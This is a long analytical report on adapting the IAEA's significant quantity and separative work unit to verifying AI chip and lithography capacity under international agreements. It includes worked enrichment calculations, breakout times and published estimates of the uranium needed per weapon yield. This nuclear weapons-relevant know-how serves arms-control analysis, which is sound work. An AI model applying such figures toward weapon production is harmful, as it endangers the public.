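# Defining a significant quantity and a capacity unit for chip lithography, on the model of nuclear safeguards

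## What would the two nuclear units have to count in chipmaking?

Nuclear safeguards are the declarations, measurements and inspections through which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Because its inspectors cannot watch every gram of uranium, the agency plans their work around a fixed amount of material and a fixed time within which they should notice that such an amount has gone missing. That amount, the significant quantity, is the first unit. The second is the separative work unit, which enrichment plant operators use to state a plant's capacity.

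In recent years, researchers have drafted international agreements that would limit or monitor AI chips, the specialised processors used to train and run large AI models. Some of these drafts also cover chip factories and their lithography scanners, the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon. Scanners resemble enrichment centrifuges in that they are scarce, and their number limits what a plant can make. Applying the nuclear units to scanners first requires deciding what each unit would count in a chip factory.

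### How much, how fast, how soon

Under nuclear safeguards, states report the amount and location of all nuclear material on their territory, and inspectors check these accounts with measurements, surveillance and visits, as Baker (2023) describes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. The IAEA reported more than 3,000 field verification activities in 2024, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations.

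The significant quantity (SQ) is the approximate amount of nuclear material for which one cannot rule out the possibility of making a nuclear explosive. For highly enriched uranium (HEU), which is at least 20% uranium-235, the IAEA sets the SQ at 25 kg of contained uranium-235. For uranium below 20%, it uses 75 kg. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, which gives both values in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, objects to the common description of the SQ as the minimum needed for a device. Inspectors use the SQ for planning, to decide how many containers to measure and how large an error they can tolerate.

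The separative work unit (SWU) measures the work needed to separate uranium into a richer and a poorer part, whatever machine does the separating. An inspector who knows how many centrifuges a plant has, and how many SWU each delivers in a year, can calculate how long the plant would need to produce one significant quantity from a given feed.

The timeliness goal sets how soon inspectors should detect a loss, which is one month for one significant quantity of HEU. An IAEA report (2025) on Iran describes a letter of 30 July 2025 in which the agency cited that goal and told Iran that verification of its HEU was overdue. The reasoning behind such goals, according to an IAEA glossary passage quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, is that detection time should roughly match conversion time, the time a state would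 need to turn diverted material into weapon components.

These numbers are linked. If the IAEA halved the significant quantity, a plant of the same capacity would produce that amount in half the time, and inspectors would have to find smaller losses in the same accounts.

### From bare wafer to computing cluster

A chip begins as a bare wafer, a thin disk of silicon that is 300 mm across in advanced factories. In the factory, or fab, the wafer moves between machines that add and remove material, as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy explains in *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*. A scanner projects an image of the circuit onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer, and later machines etch or fill the wafer according to that image. An advanced processor needs dozens of these patterned layers, one on top of another. Each pass of one wafer through a scanner is a wafer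 exposure, so a finished wafer has gone through dozens of exposures.

Leading fabs print the finest chip layers with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV, with a wavelength of 13.5 nm) and the rest with deep ultraviolet light (DUV, 193 nm in the most advanced machines). Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV scanners, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy prices at up to nearly $400 million each. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) describes EUV as required for printing modern AI chips, but its main concern is that Chinese chipmakers, led by SMIC, are acquiring and repurposing older DUV machines. A capacity unit that covered only EUV scanners would miss those machines.

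A scanner steps across the wafer, exposing one field at a time, and a field measures at most 26 × 33 mm, or 858 mm². A die, the piece of silicon that becomes a single chip, normally has to fit inside one field. Dies for large AI processors nearly fill a field, so a wafer holds only tens of them, while a wafer of phone processors can hold hundreds.

Some dies fail. The share that works is the yield, and because of it an inspector who has counted the wafers has not yet counted the chips:

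working dies = wafers × dies per wafer × yield

Suppose a fab accounts for every wafer but reports a yield of 60% when it achieves 70%. It would then have one undeclared working die for every six it declares.

Before a working die can be used as an AI chip, a packaging plant has to mount it beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, fast memory chips that feed data to the processor. This stage also depends on a few firms. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of verification measures, notes that three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the memory and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates the advanced packaging. After testing, the chips go into servers, and the servers into a cluster, a group of machines that can work on one task. A cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 MW. Analysts often express other AI chips as accelerator-equivalents,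 the number of H100s with the same rated computing performance.

A violator who diverts wafers from a fab must still obtain memory, packaging and servers. The time this takes corresponds to conversion time in nuclear safeguards.

### What the agreement would require

The units only make sense in relation to a rule, so this section assumes an agreement under which states declare their production of AI chips and any undeclared AI chip is a violation. Baker examines a hypothetical treaty of this type, whose parties give an international organisation the location, technical specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip, and do the same for the machines that make the chips. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is stricter. It adds continuous on-site verification of chip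 use, and Koopmanschap and Barten list production caps among its measures.

*Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a commentary on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives a reason to count scanners even if the forbidden item is the chip. AI chips typically last only a few years, whereas manufacturing equipment can produce chips for many years, and a state might join a treaty, build up a supply chain and then withdraw. The commentary therefore recommends tighter rules for selling equipment than for selling chips. Nuclear safeguards similarly distinguish a stock of enriched uranium from a hall of centrifuges, and this distinction is the reason for having a capacity unit as well as a significant quantity.

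Baker distinguishes several ways that chips could go undeclared. A fab could declare its machines truthfully but under-report what they produce, or it could run an undeclared machine in a declared building. A state could build an entire secret fab. Finished chips could also disappear from data centres, from storage, in transit, or on the way to destruction. To counter under-reporting, Baker suggests instruments on the chip-making machines or their power systems, checks on purchases of materials, and permanent monitoring at the factory gates.

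Secret fabs look like the smallest worry for now. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a covert fab cannot produce frontier AI chips today, because such plants are too large and complex, and they expect this to hold in the coming years. If they are right, the two units would mainly be used in declared fabs, where inspectors have access and would be looking for a small under-reported share of a large output.

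Production accounts miss the chips that already exist. The research organisation Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. A scanner unit would not help find the chips, on the order of a million, that Koopmanschap and Barten think would remain unaccounted for after further tracing.

### Where the correspondence holds

Two proposals from 2025 would control wafers and scanners as states control nuclear inputs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a "Secure Chips Agreement" modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and names wafers and EUV scanners among the supply chain's chokepoints. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists the same two inputs, along with fab inspections to check that a plant does not exceed a limit on the number of chips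 it makes. The table extends the comparison to the two nuclear units. "Chip significant quantity" is this report's term for the number of undeclared AI chips that an agreement aims to detect.

| Nuclear safeguards | Chipmaking | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium feed | Wafers | Good for counting: wafers are separate items, while uranium needs weighing and analysis |
| Centrifuge | Scanner | Fair: centrifuges do all the enriching, a scanner does one step among many |
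| Separative work unit | Some measure of exposures or scanner time | Open |
| 25 kg of uranium-235 in HEU | Chip significant quantity | Same role, but no agreed number |
| Conversion time | Time from diverted wafer to working AI chip | Good |
| Nuclear weapon | Computing cluster | Worst |

The row matching wafers to uranium fits better than it may seem. Natural uranium is common and becomes dangerous through the work centrifuges do on it, and a bare wafer is an ordinary industrial product until scanners and other machines have worked on it. The match between centrifuge and scanner is looser. Baker points out that centrifuge enrichment scatters characteristic particles that inspectors can detect at some distance, and that AI has no obvious equivalent. But the supply chain for advanced chips is far more concentrated than the one for uranium, which helps chip inspectors.

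The comparison between a weapon and a cluster of chips is the weak one. Fissile material cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction below a certain mass, so physics sets a minimum amount for a weapon. Computing has no such minimum. If a task divides evenly among chips, 9,000 of them take only about 11% longer to finish it than 10,000 would. The violator also need not keep the chips together. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run, the computation that produces an AI model.

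The amount that matters also shrinks over time, because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given capability. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect treaty limits to fall. The IAEA, by contrast, has kept its 25 kg as the basis for inspection goals for decades. A significant quantity for chips would be a negotiated convention and would need a set date for revision.

### What the verification literature has counted so far

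There appears to be no published definition of a significant quantity for lithography, though several works come close to defining part of one. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a capacity unit. It includes fab inspections among its ten methods and suggests that inspectors could use a plant's floor area or number of lithography machines to bound the number of chips it could produce. It gives no figure and no conversion from machines to chips.

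Such a bound would be most useful where a state claims to have little capacity, but it may be too loose for a large declared fab. If a plant declares 100,000 chips a year and its scanners could have made 150,000 (invented numbers), the inspector would know only that up to 50,000 chips might be missing. To narrow that gap, the inspector would need to know how the scanners spent their time, which can't be learned by counting machines.

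On the amount, Baker's stated aim is to verify that "not many" cutting-edge AI chips are in use at undeclared locations. A footnote adds that "many" has to mean a lower number for each separate check than for the treaty as a whole, since the tolerated errors would otherwise add up. Numbers appear only in an appendix on inspection costs, where Baker assumes that a serious violation takes 10,000 to 100,000 AI chips running for a year. The appendix also contains a formula for how many chips inspectors must examine, at random, to catch a violation:

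n = F × log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

Here p is the desired probability of detection, M the number of chips in a violation, N the number of chips in the whole pool, and F the number of rounds of checks per year. Baker sets p at 90% and N at a deliberately high 2.5 billion. With one round a year and M at 100,000, the formula gives about 58,000 examinations. With M at 10,000, it gives about 576,000, which Baker rounds to 580,000, so detecting a violation one tenth the size takes about ten times as many examinations. M serves as a significant quantity in this calculation, although Baker offers it as a rough input to a cost estimate, not as a goal for inspectors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is also approximate, limiting its study to the use of "thousands of AI chips for multiple months".

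Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for an AI counterpart to each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states, for both model development and computing hardware. The tool closest to material accounting is the physical inventory listing, an itemised list of all nuclear material at a facility. Krawec's counterpart is a confidential report of all the hardware in a data centre, which she rates as hardly feasible at present because no central body exists to demand it. In the nuclear system, the listing is used in a calculation that compares the facility's records with what inspectors find. Krawec describes that step for uranium, but for AI she sets no amount at which a discrepancy would matter, and she starts at the data centre, after the chips have been made.

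Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight earlier proposals for international AI agreements. Six include tracking chip production, three include fab inspections and two include production caps. Their own contribution is the "enforcement breaking point", the threshold at which a given measure stops working. For detecting hidden data centres, they put it at roughly 10,000 accelerator-equivalents, provided that nobody is actively concealing the site. With concealment, they cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000. They acknowledge that the lower figure rests on a single analysis of what open research can detect. The breaking point is also based on what detectors can find, whereas the IAEA's 25 kg figure is based on what a bomb-maker would need, and inspectors must then find ways to detect that amount.

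## How did the IAEA arrive at 25 kilograms?

The 25 kg figure comes from an estimate of how much highly enriched uranium one simple nuclear weapon would need. The IAEA adopted it in the 1970s as a provisional value for planning inspections. The agency still uses it, although critics have long argued that it is too high and an IAEA spokesman once conceded the point.

### Five values in two classes

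The IAEA (2022), in the current edition of its *Safeguards Glossary*, lists the SQ, the rough amount at which it can no longer rule out a nuclear explosive, for five materials:

| Class | Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Direct use | Plutonium (less than 80% plutonium-238) | 8 kg of plutonium |
| Direct use | Uranium-233 | 8 kg of uranium-233 |
| Direct use | HEU (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
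| Indirect use | Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 t of natural or 20 t of depleted uranium) |
| Indirect use | Thorium | 20 t of thorium |

None of these is a critical mass, the smallest amount of a material that can sustain a chain reaction. A state has to divert more material than the finished weapon will contain, because some is lost as scrap and residue when the state converts it to metal and shapes it into weapon parts. The IAEA includes these unavoidable losses in the SQ.

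Uranium-235 appears twice because the IAEA separates direct-use from indirect-use material. Direct-use material can go into a weapon without further enrichment or transmutation, the conversion of one element or isotope into another in a reactor. Indirect-use material needs one of these steps first. Both steps take time, and enrichment also leaves some of the uranium-235 behind.

By this report's calculation, one SQ of natural uranium yields about 1.6 SQs of HEU. That SQ is ten tonnes, which at 0.711% uranium-235 contain about 71 kg of the isotope. If a plant enriches the uranium to 93.5% and leaves 0.3% in its waste stream, about 41 kg of the uranium-235 ends up in the product and 30 kg in the waste.

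The same 75 kg is a much looser standard for uranium just below 20%, because most of the enrichment work is already done and little uranium-235 is lost in further enrichment. In a paper for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, Thomas Cochran calculated the result for 375 kg of uranium at 20%, which contains 75 kg of uranium-235. Further enrichment turns it into 79 to 80 kg of uranium at 93.5%, or about three SQs of HEU.

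The count also jumps at 20% enrichment. By the IAEA's values, 300 kg of uranium at 19.9% amounts to 0.8 SQ, and the same weight at 20% amounts to 2.4 SQs. Another safeguards unit, the effective kilogram, avoids this jump. For uranium enriched to 1% or above, it is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment, expressed as a fraction, so the 300 kg come to about 12 effective kilograms at either enrichment. The IAEA uses this unit in defining a nuclear facility, so a laboratory counts as one if it customarily uses more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material.

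### From a bomb estimate to a planning value

In a booklet on the aims and limits of its safeguards, the IAEA (1983) traces the direct-use values to "threshold amounts", estimates of the material needed for a single explosive device. It cites an expert report to the United Nations (1967) as its source. The General Assembly had asked those experts about the effects of nuclear weapons and about what acquiring them would mean for a state's security and economy, not about how to plan inspections.

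The model safeguards agreement that the IAEA drew up for the Non-Proliferation Treaty commits the agency to timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities" but does not define that amount. The IAEA gave the question to its Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of technical experts, which worked on it for several years and submitted its values in 1977. According to Cochran's paper for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, the panel described them as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements. The IAEA acknowledged in its booklet that nobody could deduce such numbers from physical or technical axioms and that policy had to play a part in choosing them.

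One policy choice was which kind of state to plan for. Thomas Shea, an IAEA official, wrote in 1992 that the values relate to a "first nuclear explosive" made by a state without nuclear weapons. The IAEA acknowledged in 1983 that an experienced weapon state can make a weapon with much less material, but set this aside as a special case. It added that a single SQ would have hardly any political or military meaning for a state with an arsenal.

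When the IAEA adopted the threshold amounts, it kept the weights but changed what they referred to. The threshold for uranium was 25 kg of metal containing at least 90 to 95% uranium-235. The SQ is 25 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more. That is about 27 kg of uranium at 93% enrichment, or 125 kg at 20%. Inspectors can therefore apply one number to every kind of HEU, but the number no longer describes the amount of metal in a particular bomb.

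The values were originally provisional but are still in use. They were in the first safeguards glossary, of 1980, and the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2001) has the same definition and numbers as the 2022 edition.

### What inspectors do with the number

The IAEA uses the SQ in both components of its inspection goal for a facility, quantity and timeliness. To meet the quantity component, inspectors must do enough checking to conclude that nobody diverted one SQ or more during a material balance period (the time between two full inventories) and that the plant did not secretly produce or separate direct-use material. The timeliness component concerns the abrupt removal of one SQ and determines how often inspectors return between inventories.

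The IAEA also uses the SQ to help decide which discrepancies to pursue. Under the rules in its 2001 glossary, a mismatch of one SQ or more in a plant's records is a possible anomaly, and the IAEA does not consider the inspection goal fully attained until the mismatch is resolved.

Actual goals can differ widely from one SQ. At a typical research reactor, inspectors count fuel assemblies and aim to notice if even one is missing. According to the IAEA booklet, such an assembly normally holds no more than 400 g of HEU, less than a sixtieth of 25 kg. At a few plants that processed large amounts of low-enriched uranium in bulk, the agency had to accept a goal of up to five SQs because of measurement error and other factors. It argued that a state would still have to enrich the diverted uranium or irradiate it in a reactor, which would give inspectors another chance to detect the diversion.

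A state could also take less than one SQ from each of many facilities. The IAEA considered this in 1983 and judged it unattractive to a violator, since many operators and their staff would have to cooperate. The agency thought that guarding against it fully would require more intrusive inspections than states would accept.

The IAEA has since tailored its inspection plans more closely to each state, but it still uses the SQ in them. For instance, a plan may specify how likely inspectors should be to detect the diversion of one SQ within a certain time.

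### Is 25 kilograms too high?

Cochran and Paine (1995) made the most detailed criticism of the values in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, a report for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. They estimated how much HEU a pure fission weapon needs for a given explosive yield and level of designer skill. Yield is measured in kilotons, each equal to the explosion of 1,000 tons of TNT.

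| Yield (kilotons) | HEU at low technical capability | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 kg | 4 kg | 2.5 kg |
| 5 | 11 kg | 6 kg | 3.5 kg |
| 10 | 13 kg | 7 kg | 4 kg |
| 20 | 16 kg | 9 kg | 5 kg |

Cochran and Paine's historical evidence supports the lower end of the range. The Nagasaki bomb contained 6.1 kg of plutonium and yielded about 20 kilotons, and they estimated that the same design with 3 kg would have yielded one kiloton. In 1951 the United States tested one device with 1 to 2 kg of plutonium and another with 5 to 6 kg of HEU, and each yielded about one kiloton. They argued that inspectors should assume a skilled adversary, because much of the design knowledge had become public by the 1990s. They proposed cutting the SQ to 1 kg for plutonium and uranium-233 and to 3 kg for uranium-235 in HEU, roughly an eightfold reduction.

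They also rejected the allowance for losses, because a state can recover much of its scrap. And since a state can collect material from several places, they wanted the SQ to be considerably smaller than the amount in one weapon.

How excessive 25 kg looks depends on the weapon and the skill of the state building it. The proposed 3 kg assumes a skilled state that is content with one kiloton. The same estimates give 16 kg of HEU for an unskilled state that wants a 20-kiloton bomb, which leaves more than a third of the 25 kg for losses, a generous but not absurd allowance. The estimates are hard to check because the true minimum amounts are secret. Cochran told the *New York Times* that he relied on his own calculations, government documents and conversations with weapon experts who wished to remain anonymous.

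The critics have official support on plutonium, for which the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg, half the IAEA's value. George Moore of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies attributes the difference to different assumptions about the adversary. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the US government on nuclear weapons, wanted the IAEA to lower its value to 4 kg or less. Carson Mark, a former head of weapon design at Los Alamos, disagreed. He doubted that terrorist groups could build a bomb with less material, and called a lower standard a "self-deluding mistake". But IAEA safeguards are chiefly meant to detect diversion by governments, whose capabilities differ from those of terrorist groups.

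The IAEA replied to the two critics in September 1994, in a letter that Cochran and Paine reprint. It said it had reviewed the values repeatedly and each time found too little reason to change them. It said the reviews had considered the mass and isotopic composition of the material, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of safeguards. It added that safeguards do not suddenly fail below 8 or 25 kg, because inspectors have some probability of detecting the diversion of any amount. This is true, but the probability falls as the amount shrinks, and the critics were worried about small amounts.

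An IAEA spokesman, David Kyd, told the *Wall Street Journal* more bluntly that the agency had known for some time that its estimates were too high, but that the member states set the benchmarks and preferred the higher values, partly because of the cost. Stricter values could easily double the $68 million that the IAEA then spent on inspections each year. Moore similarly estimates that if the IAEA halved the SQ for plutonium from 8 kg to 4 kg, inspectors would have to come about twice as often. He accepts that the present values may leave an arguable "hole" in the system and wants the IAEA to keep evaluating the risk.

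One problem is that people outside the IAEA use the planning value to measure how many bombs a state could build. In 1994 the CIA estimated that North Korea had 8 to 9 kg of separated plutonium, enough for one or two bombs by the usual rule of thumb. The Natural Resources Defense Council argued that the same plutonium might be enough for five or more bombs with more advanced designs. People could misread a published number of AI chips in the same way.

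### Choices for a chip counterpart

Negotiators who wanted a significant quantity for AI chips would first need to agree on a reference violation, the counterpart to a state's first simple bomb. A first bomb works as the reference for nuclear safeguards because most states have no nuclear weapons and have placed their nuclear material under safeguards. A treaty that also bound the nuclear-armed states would be harder to design. *Addressing Disparities in a Non-Discriminatory Fissile Material Treaty* (2023), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, considers a ban on producing fissile material for weapons and lists the meaning of "significant quantity" among the first problems that existing stocks outside safeguards would create. Chips would raise a similar problem because some countries already have very large numbers of them. A diversion that would transform the position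 of a country with few chips might hardly matter to one with many. Negotiators could set different amounts for different countries, or choose one amount strict enough for the country with the fewest chips.

They would also have to decide where in production to count, because that determines how to treat losses. If the SQ is a number of working chips, inspectors who count wafers must rely on a yield figure that the fab can understate, and must add an allowance for chips that fail in packaging. Cochran and Paine's objection about recovering scrap is weaker for chips, because a fab cannot melt down a failed die and remake it, although it can often sell a partly defective one with the faulty sections switched off.

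Dividing the material into classes is easier to carry over to chips. A finished accelerator resembles direct-use material, while a processed wafer or a bare die resembles indirect-use material, because wafers and dies still need work before anyone can compute with them. An agreement could therefore allow a larger amount of them. But if it copied the jump at 20% enrichment, so that chips above some performance level counted fully and those below it counted for a third, manufacturers would have a reason to design chips just below the line. A sliding scale, like the one in the effective kilogram, would remove that incentive.

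Finally, someone must have the authority to change the number. The nuclear values are not in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA states that its glossary has no legal status, so revising them would not require a treaty amendment. But they have stayed the same for over four decades, in part because the member states that would have to approve stricter values would also have to pay for the extra inspections. If the parties to a chip agreement were in the same position, they would probably keep their first number too, even after better algorithms made it too high. Negotiators could write an expiry date into the agreement, so that the old value lapses unless the parties renew it. A scheduled review might not be enough, since the IAEA reviewed its values repeatedly and kept them.

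## What does a separative work unit measure?

The separative work unit (SWU) measures how much separation an enrichment plant performs. Weight alone is not enough to measure this, because the same centrifuges can enrich a large amount of uranium slightly or a small amount strongly. The SWU therefore combines a balance of the uranium entering and leaving the plant with a formula that assigns a value to each enrichment level.

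### Feed, product and tails

An enrichment plant takes in one stream of uranium, the feed, and puts out two, the enriched product and the depleted tails. If no uranium is lost, the total weight must balance, and so must the weight of uranium-235:

F = P + W

F·xF = P·xP + W·xW

F, P and W are the weights of uranium in the feed, product and tails, and xF, xP and xW are the fractions of it that are uranium-235. Together the two equations give the feed needed for a given product:

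F = P × (xP − xW) / (xF − xW)

The operator chooses how much uranium-235 to leave in the tails. Leaving less saves feed but takes more work.

At 90% enrichment, the 25 kg of uranium-235 in one significant quantity (SQ) corresponds to 27.8 kg of uranium. To make that from natural uranium (0.711% uranium-235) with 0.3% left in the tails, the plant needs

F = 27.78 × (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) ≈ 6,062 kg

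of natural uranium and discards about 6,035 kg as tails. The feed contains 43 kg of uranium-235, and 18 kg of that stays in the tails.

### A value for each enrichment level

A centrifuge changes the enrichment of the gas only slightly in one pass. The change is proportional to x(1 − x), where x is the enrichment, so it is largest for an even mixture of the two isotopes and shrinks to zero as the gas approaches a pure isotope. Judged by this change alone, a machine would seem about 35 times as effective on an even mixture as on natural uranium, although it runs the same way on both.

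The physicist Paul Dirac first dealt with this problem in 1941, as Barzashka and Oelrich explain in *Separation Theory*. His approach gives each kilogram of uranium a value, V(x), that depends only on its enrichment, x. A machine's work is the total value of what comes out minus the total value of what went in. This measure is fair only if a given machine adds the same value whatever the enrichment of its feed.

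That requirement determines the formula. De la Garza, Garrett and Murphy (1960), in *Some Value Functions for Multicomponent Isotope Separation*, derive it for a single stage that splits its feed into two equal streams, one enriched to x + δ and the other depleted to x − δ. For each kilogram in either stream, the gain in value is

V(x + δ) + V(x − δ) − 2V(x) ≈ δ² × V″(x)

where V″ is the second derivative of V. Because δ is proportional to x(1 − x), the gain is the same at every enrichment only if V″(x) is proportional to 1/[x(1 − x)]². Setting the constant of proportionality to one fixes the size of the unit, and the simplest solution is

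V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

One could add a constant or a multiple of x to this function, but those terms cancel when the weights balance. The separative work for the whole plant is then

separative work = P·V(xP) + W·V(xW) − F·V(xF)

V is zero at 50% uranium-235 and rises towards 0% and 100%. Even worthless tails have a high "value" in this sense, because removing uranium-235 from them took work.

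V is a pure number, so separative work is measured in kilograms, but these are not kilograms of any material. MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001), a class handout, treats one SWU as equal to one kilogram of separative work.

### One significant quantity, from three kinds of feed

For the natural uranium example, the formula gives V(0.90) = 1.758, V(0.003) = 5.771 and V(0.00711) = 4.869. The separative work is

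27.78 × 1.758 + 6,035 × 5.771 − 6,062 × 4.869 ≈ 5,360 SWU

or about 193 SWU per kilogram of product. Barzashka and Oelrich reach the same total.

The separative work needed falls quickly as the enrichment of the feed rises. The table shows this report's calculations for one SQ at 90% enrichment, with an assumed tails enrichment in each row.

| Uranium-235 in feed | Uranium-235 in tails | Feed needed | Work needed |
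|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 0.3% | 6,062 kg | 5,360 SWU |
| 0.711% (natural) | 0.4% | 8,003 kg | 4,730 SWU |
| 4.5% | 0.3% | 593 kg | 1,660 SWU |
| 4.5% | 2% | 978 kg | 880 SWU |
| 60% | 0.3% | 42 kg | 126 SWU |
| 60% | 20% | 49 kg | 62 SWU |

With 0.3% tails, uranium at 4.5% has received 69% of the work needed to reach 90%, and uranium at 60% has received almost 98%. Most of the work goes into the early steps, when the plant still has tonnes of uranium-238 to remove. Once the uranium reaches 4.5%, only about 600 kg of the original six tonnes is left to process.

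Iran's stockpile shows the effect on a larger scale. Before the Israeli and American attacks of June 2025, Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. The Princeton physicist Rob Goldston, in *Iran’s Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, estimates that producing it took about 55,330 SWU and that bringing it to 90% would take only 564 more. His second figure matches a calculation that assumes the tails contain 20% uranium-235. Such tails would be wasteful in a commercial plant, but a state in a hurry could accept them and process them again later.

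### From work to time

Dividing the work needed by the plant's capacity in SWU per year gives the time:

time = separative work needed / SWU per year

Breakout time is the time needed to do the separative work for one SQ of weapons-grade uranium. Goldston estimates the capacity of a cascade (a group of connected centrifuges) of 175 Iranian IR-6 machines at 912 SWU per year. At that rate, the cascade could produce one SQ in 25 days from uranium already enriched to 60%, but would need almost six years starting from natural uranium.

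Breakout time was central to the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers. American negotiators were told to lengthen it from weeks to one year, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). The deal limited Iran to enriching with 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, its oldest and weakest type, and rated them at about 1 SWU each per year. Starting from natural uranium, with 0.3% tails, they would need 5,360 / 5,060 = 1.06 years, or nearly 13 months, to produce one significant quantity.

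The deal also let Iran keep 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, at up to 3.67% enrichment. Uranium makes up 67.6% of the gas's weight, so the limit allowed about 203 kg of uranium. This report calculates that enriching that stock had already taken about 940 SWU. Subtracting it leaves about 4,420 SWU, or ten and a half months if each IR-1 delivers a full SWU per year. The Washington Institute put their average at 0.75 to 1 SWU per year in 2015, and at 0.75 the same calculation gives 14 months.

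The one-year target lies between these two results, though officials did more than this division to make their estimates. *Uranium*, a chapter of a guide to the deal, explains that they used the machines' observed performance and considered that Iran had not arranged its cascades to produce HEU efficiently. *Coming Up Short* uses a cruder model in which Iran adds machines during the breakout, and estimates nine months plus time to rearrange the cascades.

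Negotiators could trade one limit against another without changing the breakout time. Defense One notes that a deal could have allowed a larger stockpile and fewer centrifuges. By this report's calculation, another 100 kg of uranium at 3.67% would have contained about 470 SWU, and Iran would have had to give up about 530 IR-1s to compensate.

### Properties of a good capacity unit

Negotiators could make such trades because the SWU has several properties that any capacity unit for inspectors should have, and against which a later section tests the candidates for lithography:

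- It adds up. Ten identical centrifuges do ten times the work of one, and the work of successive steps can also be summed. With 0.3% tails throughout, bringing natural uranium to 4.5% takes about 3,700 SWU for one SQ, and the rest of the way takes 1,660.
- It does not depend on the technology. De la Garza and colleagues worked on gaseous diffusion, which forces the gas through porous barriers. Engineers use the same unit for centrifuges and lasers.
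- It does not depend on the feed. A centrifuge has essentially the same rating whether it works on natural or enriched uranium, so inspectors can state a plant's capacity without knowing what it will make.
- Inspectors can measure it from what goes into the machines and what comes out.
- It converts into significant quantities, once someone specifies the feed, the tails and the enrichment of the product.

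The Iran deal included a procedure for measuring the capacity of newer centrifuges. The EU's diplomatic service published it as *Procedure to determine the SWU attribution to the IR-1, IR-2m and IR-4* (2016). The IAEA would choose a cascade at random. Iran would run it on natural uranium for nine hours at a steady flow, then collect the product and tails for another three. Both sides would weigh the output and analyse their own samples, and the SWU formula would give the rating per machine. The parties skipped the test for the IR-1 and assigned it 1.0 SWU per year based on experience.

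These ratings were to determine how many new centrifuges Iran could install when it replaced its old ones. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) quotes the terms. Iran could have 3,500 IR-4 centrifuges if each delivered 3.6 SWU per year or less, and 2,500 if each delivered 5 or more. Between those ratings, the number would fall in proportion. At either rating, the total came to about 12,500 SWU per year. But the limit stayed at 2,500 for ratings above 5, so machines that delivered 6 SWU per year would have given Iran 15,000. The institute warned that this rewarded Iran for making its centrifuges faster. A cap on total SWU would have avoided the problem.

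### Limits of the unit

Capacity in SWU per year measures how much enrichment work a plant can do in a year, not how much material it holds. A plant with a large capacity may hold no HEU, and the same machines can serve a civilian or a military purpose. Barzashka and Oelrich calculate that a year's fuel for one large power reactor takes about 109,000 SWU. The same capacity could produce enough HEU from natural uranium for 20 bombs a year.

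The formula also assumes an ideal cascade, which never mixes streams of different enrichment. Real plants do some mixing, which undoes separation, so they need more work than the formula gives. De la Garza and colleagues note that a plant's capacity carries over to a different product only if the operator rearranges the stages or adjusts the flows between them. Their derivation assumes that each stage separates the isotopes only slightly, so it may fit some laser processes less well.

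Ratings can also be uncertain or ambiguous. In 2020, estimates of Iran's breakout time ranged from three to six months, and the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) attributes this partly to poor public data on the advanced centrifuges. The Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* points out that some ratings count kilograms of uranium and others count kilograms of uranium hexafluoride. Anyone who confuses the two will misjudge capacity by a third or more.

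A state can also add machines during a breakout. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that the deal's twelve-month breakout time would have dropped to seven months if Iran had reinstalled its stored IR-2m centrifuges. *Coming Up Short* estimates that Iran could now produce the material for a weapon in six to seven months, even starting with no centrifuges installed and no enriched uranium. That estimate assumes that Iran has enough modern machines in storage or can make them quickly, which nobody outside the country can currently verify.

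A plant's SWU rating does not depend on its technology, so it does not indicate how easy the plant is to find. NTI's *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment* cites a 2016 estimate that a laser plant smaller than a basketball court could make about 30 kg of 90% uranium a year. Making that much from natural uranium with 0.3% tails takes about 5,800 SWU, more than the 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges could deliver in a year. Two plants with the same rating may therefore need very different inspections.

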